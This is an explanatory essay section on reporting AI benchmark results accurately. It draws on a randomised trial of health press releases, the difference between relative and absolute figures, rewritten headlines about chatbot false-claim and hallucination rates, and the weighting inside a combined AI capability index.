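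### A trial of more accurate press releases

The best evidence that reporting rules can work comes from health news. *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial of 312 press releases from nine British press offices. Shortly before each release went out, the researchers assigned it to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested wording that matched the strength of the evidence, such as "may increase cancer risk" for a study that had found only a correlation. For the second, they suggested adding a statement on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group received both suggestions, and the control group received an irrelevant one, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink".

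Press officers could reject the suggestions. The researchers then collected 2,257 news stories and coded them without knowing which group each press release had been in.

| Share of news stories | Change suggested | Change not suggested | Press release had the feature | Press release lacked it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 56% | 52% | 60% | 32% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 62% | 60% | 67% | 39% |
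| Story said whether the study could show cause | 15% | 10% | 20% | under 1% |

The first two columns of figures compare the randomly assigned groups, so they are the proper test of the suggestions. Only the difference in headlines was too large to attribute to chance, and it appeared in the group that got both suggestions. When the researchers suggested only more accurate wording, 49% of news headlines matched the evidence, no better than the control group's 52%.

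The last two columns compare press releases by their final content. The differences are much larger, but this comparison isn't randomized, so it can't show that the press releases caused them. The earlier studies of exaggeration have the same limitation.

The randomly assigned groups had very similar press releases, which limited what the trial could detect. Many press officers already used careful wording, and they accepted only 41% of the suggested changes to headlines. About 76% of press-release headlines in the groups with suggested wording matched the evidence, against 70% in the others. Even if a careful press-release headline raised the share of careful news headlines by the full 28 points in the table, this 6-point difference would change the news share by less than 2 points. The small effect found in the trial therefore doesn't show that careful wording makes little difference, but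 it can't confirm the 28-point effect either.

Careful wording didn't appear to reduce press releases' news coverage. With or without suggested wording, 55% of them led to at least one news story. The margin of error is wide, though, so the suggested wording could have lowered that share to about 46% or raised it to about 61%. Press releases that contained a caveat got more coverage than those without one (66% against 52%), but that comparison wasn't randomized either. Adams and colleagues also cite research in which caveats made readers see scientists as less confident without making the story less interesting.

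Press offices can also change their habits without a trial. The share of draft press releases about correlational studies that included an explicit caveat rose from under 10% in 2014 and 2015 to over 30% during the trial, before the researchers had suggested any changes. This rise is consistent with *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news*, which found that overstated claims fell between 2014 and 2015. However, offices that volunteer for such a trial are probably more careful than most.

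#### How far this applies to AI

The health trial supports stating a figure's conditions in the announcement, because health and AI reporters both work from announcements. But the trial tested words such as "may" and statements about cause, not denominators or changes to a benchmark. The press offices in the trial also belonged to universities, journals and funders. An AI company's launch post is partly an advertisement, so the company has more to lose from a caveat.

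Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, could run a similar trial on AI news. It could add the share of all questions that the model got wrong to a randomly chosen half of its announcements, then count how many articles about each half describe the hallucination rate correctly. Unlike the health researchers, it would control the wording of its announcements, so it could make the two groups differ as much as it wanted.

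### Relative and absolute changes

Health reporting also shows why readers need absolute numbers. In October 1995, British drug regulators warned that some newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of a serious blood clot. The increase was from about 1 in 7,000 women to about 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and abortions in England and Wales rose the following year. One case can't show how much of this came from the word "doubled", but a woman who knew only the relative figure couldn't tell that the risk was still very small.

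Relative changes cause the same problem in AI news. OpenAI reported roughly 60% fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant. That could mean a fall from 10% to 4%, which would spare a user six errors in every 100 answers, or a fall from 1% to 0.4%, which would spare less than one.

In AI tests, the absolute figure can be less trustworthy than the relative one because it depends more on how hard the questions are and how strict the grader is. Reporters should therefore give both figures and make clear that the absolute one applies to the test questions.

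### Two headlines rewritten

The first headline below is from NewsGuard's announcement of its August 2025 audit, and the second is from Voss's article on Gemini 4 Carbon.

| | Alarming | Reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Original | AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year | Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate |
| Rewritten | Chatbots Repeat False Claims on 35% of NewsGuard Prompts | Gemini 4 Carbon Rarely Guesses in Test of Hard Facts |
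| First sentence of the story | Ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of replies in August, against 20% in July and 18% a year earlier. | Google's model gave wrong answers to 4.2% of the questions it failed to get right, or at most about 2.3% of all questions. |

In the first headline, "chatbots" replaces "AI" because NewsGuard tested nothing else, and "of NewsGuard prompts" is there so readers know what the 35% is a share of. The rewrite drops "nearly doubles in one year" because the direction of the trend depends on which months the writer compares. The first sentence still reports the rise, but the July figure shows how much the rate can change in a month. The story should also report that a third of the prompts came from a "malign actor" seeking help to spread falsehoods, and that the chatbots had stopped declining to answer.

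The percentage is hard to understand without its denominator, so the second rewrite moves it into the story. "Rarely guesses" describes what the rate measures, and "test of hard facts" keeps readers from applying the result to summaries or web searches. The story should add the model's accuracy, the test's instruction to decline when unsure, and the 11% rate at a higher effort setting.

A reader might still find the first rewrite alarming and the second reassuring. Both reactions are reasonable, because repeating a false claim in 35% of replies is bad and rarely guessing is good.

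### Objections to the rules

The rewritten headlines name the test and are only four and eight characters longer than the originals, so length is a weak excuse for leaving it out. But no headline has room for the denominator, the version and the effort setting as well, and people who read only the headline will miss them. The headline therefore has to be true without those details, even if that means leaving out the number. Careful headlines may also attract fewer clicks. The health trial doesn't show whether they do, because it measured whether journalists covered a press release, not how many people read the story.

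**An early warning can be valuable even when the evidence is thin.** OpenAI's PersonQA results were an early warning from a single company's test, and o3 later did badly at answering from documents too. A reporter who had waited for that second test would have left users uninformed for months. The objection is therefore a good reason to publish before a second test exists, but it doesn't justify writing that AI is getting worse, since the headline "OpenAI's new model makes more errors in company test" would have warned the same users.

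A lower bar for bad news than for good news is right for a specific hazard, such as dangerous medical advice, because ignoring a real danger usually does more harm than ignoring a real improvement. For trends, a lower bar would mislead readers even if every story were accurate. Suppose nothing is changing, and by chance ten tests show a rise in errors and ten show a fall. If reporters publish every rise at once but publish a fall only when a second test confirms it, about half of the falls will go unreported. Readers will then see ten stories about AI getting worse and about five about it getting better.

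**Companies can use caveats to get bad results ignored.** McCaslin and colleagues recall that the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years, and that the tobacco industry promoted flawed research. An AI company can call any unwelcome test unrepresentative, and it often holds the data that would show whether that's true. Reporters can guard against this by asking how much of the result a caveat explains. OpenAI's explanation for the rise in o3's errors, for example, accounted for only about half of it. If the company won't supply the numbers, the reporter should say so and give the caveat less weight.

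This objection holds when outsiders can't check a company's explanation at all. It is a reason to ask more of developers than of reporters, and to look for missing caveats in favourable results as carefully as we examine the caveats attached to bad ones.

### The case for and against a single index

Reporters could avoid relying on one test by quoting an index that combines several. Artificial Analysis combines nine tests in its Intelligence Index, which it calls more useful for comparing language models than any other existing metric. A reporter who always quotes the same index can't pick whichever test suits the story, and chance errors in individual tests partly cancel out. Models that do well on one test of general capability also tend to do well on others, so a single number loses less information about capability than it might seem to.

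The Artificial Analysis index total loses much of the information about reliability. Artificial Analysis publishes the index's weights, but a reader who sees only the total doesn't know them. The hallucination rate counts for 5% of the index and coding for 25%. A model that cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 4%, roughly the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the best models on that measure, would gain 2.75 points. It would gain just as much by raising its average coding score by 11 points. A model could therefore start guessing far more often and still rise in the index if its coding improved enough.

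No set of weights is right for everyone, since a lawyer might care more about false answers than about code, and a programmer might not. The mix of tests also changes. Artificial Analysis removed a test of workplace tasks from version 5.0 of the index, so a trend line that runs across versions has the same problem as one that joins two versions of a single test.

An index works well for a headline about which model is most capable overall, if the story names the index and its version. For a headline about reliability, the share of all questions a model answered wrongly on a named test is almost as short and much easier to interpret than an index score.
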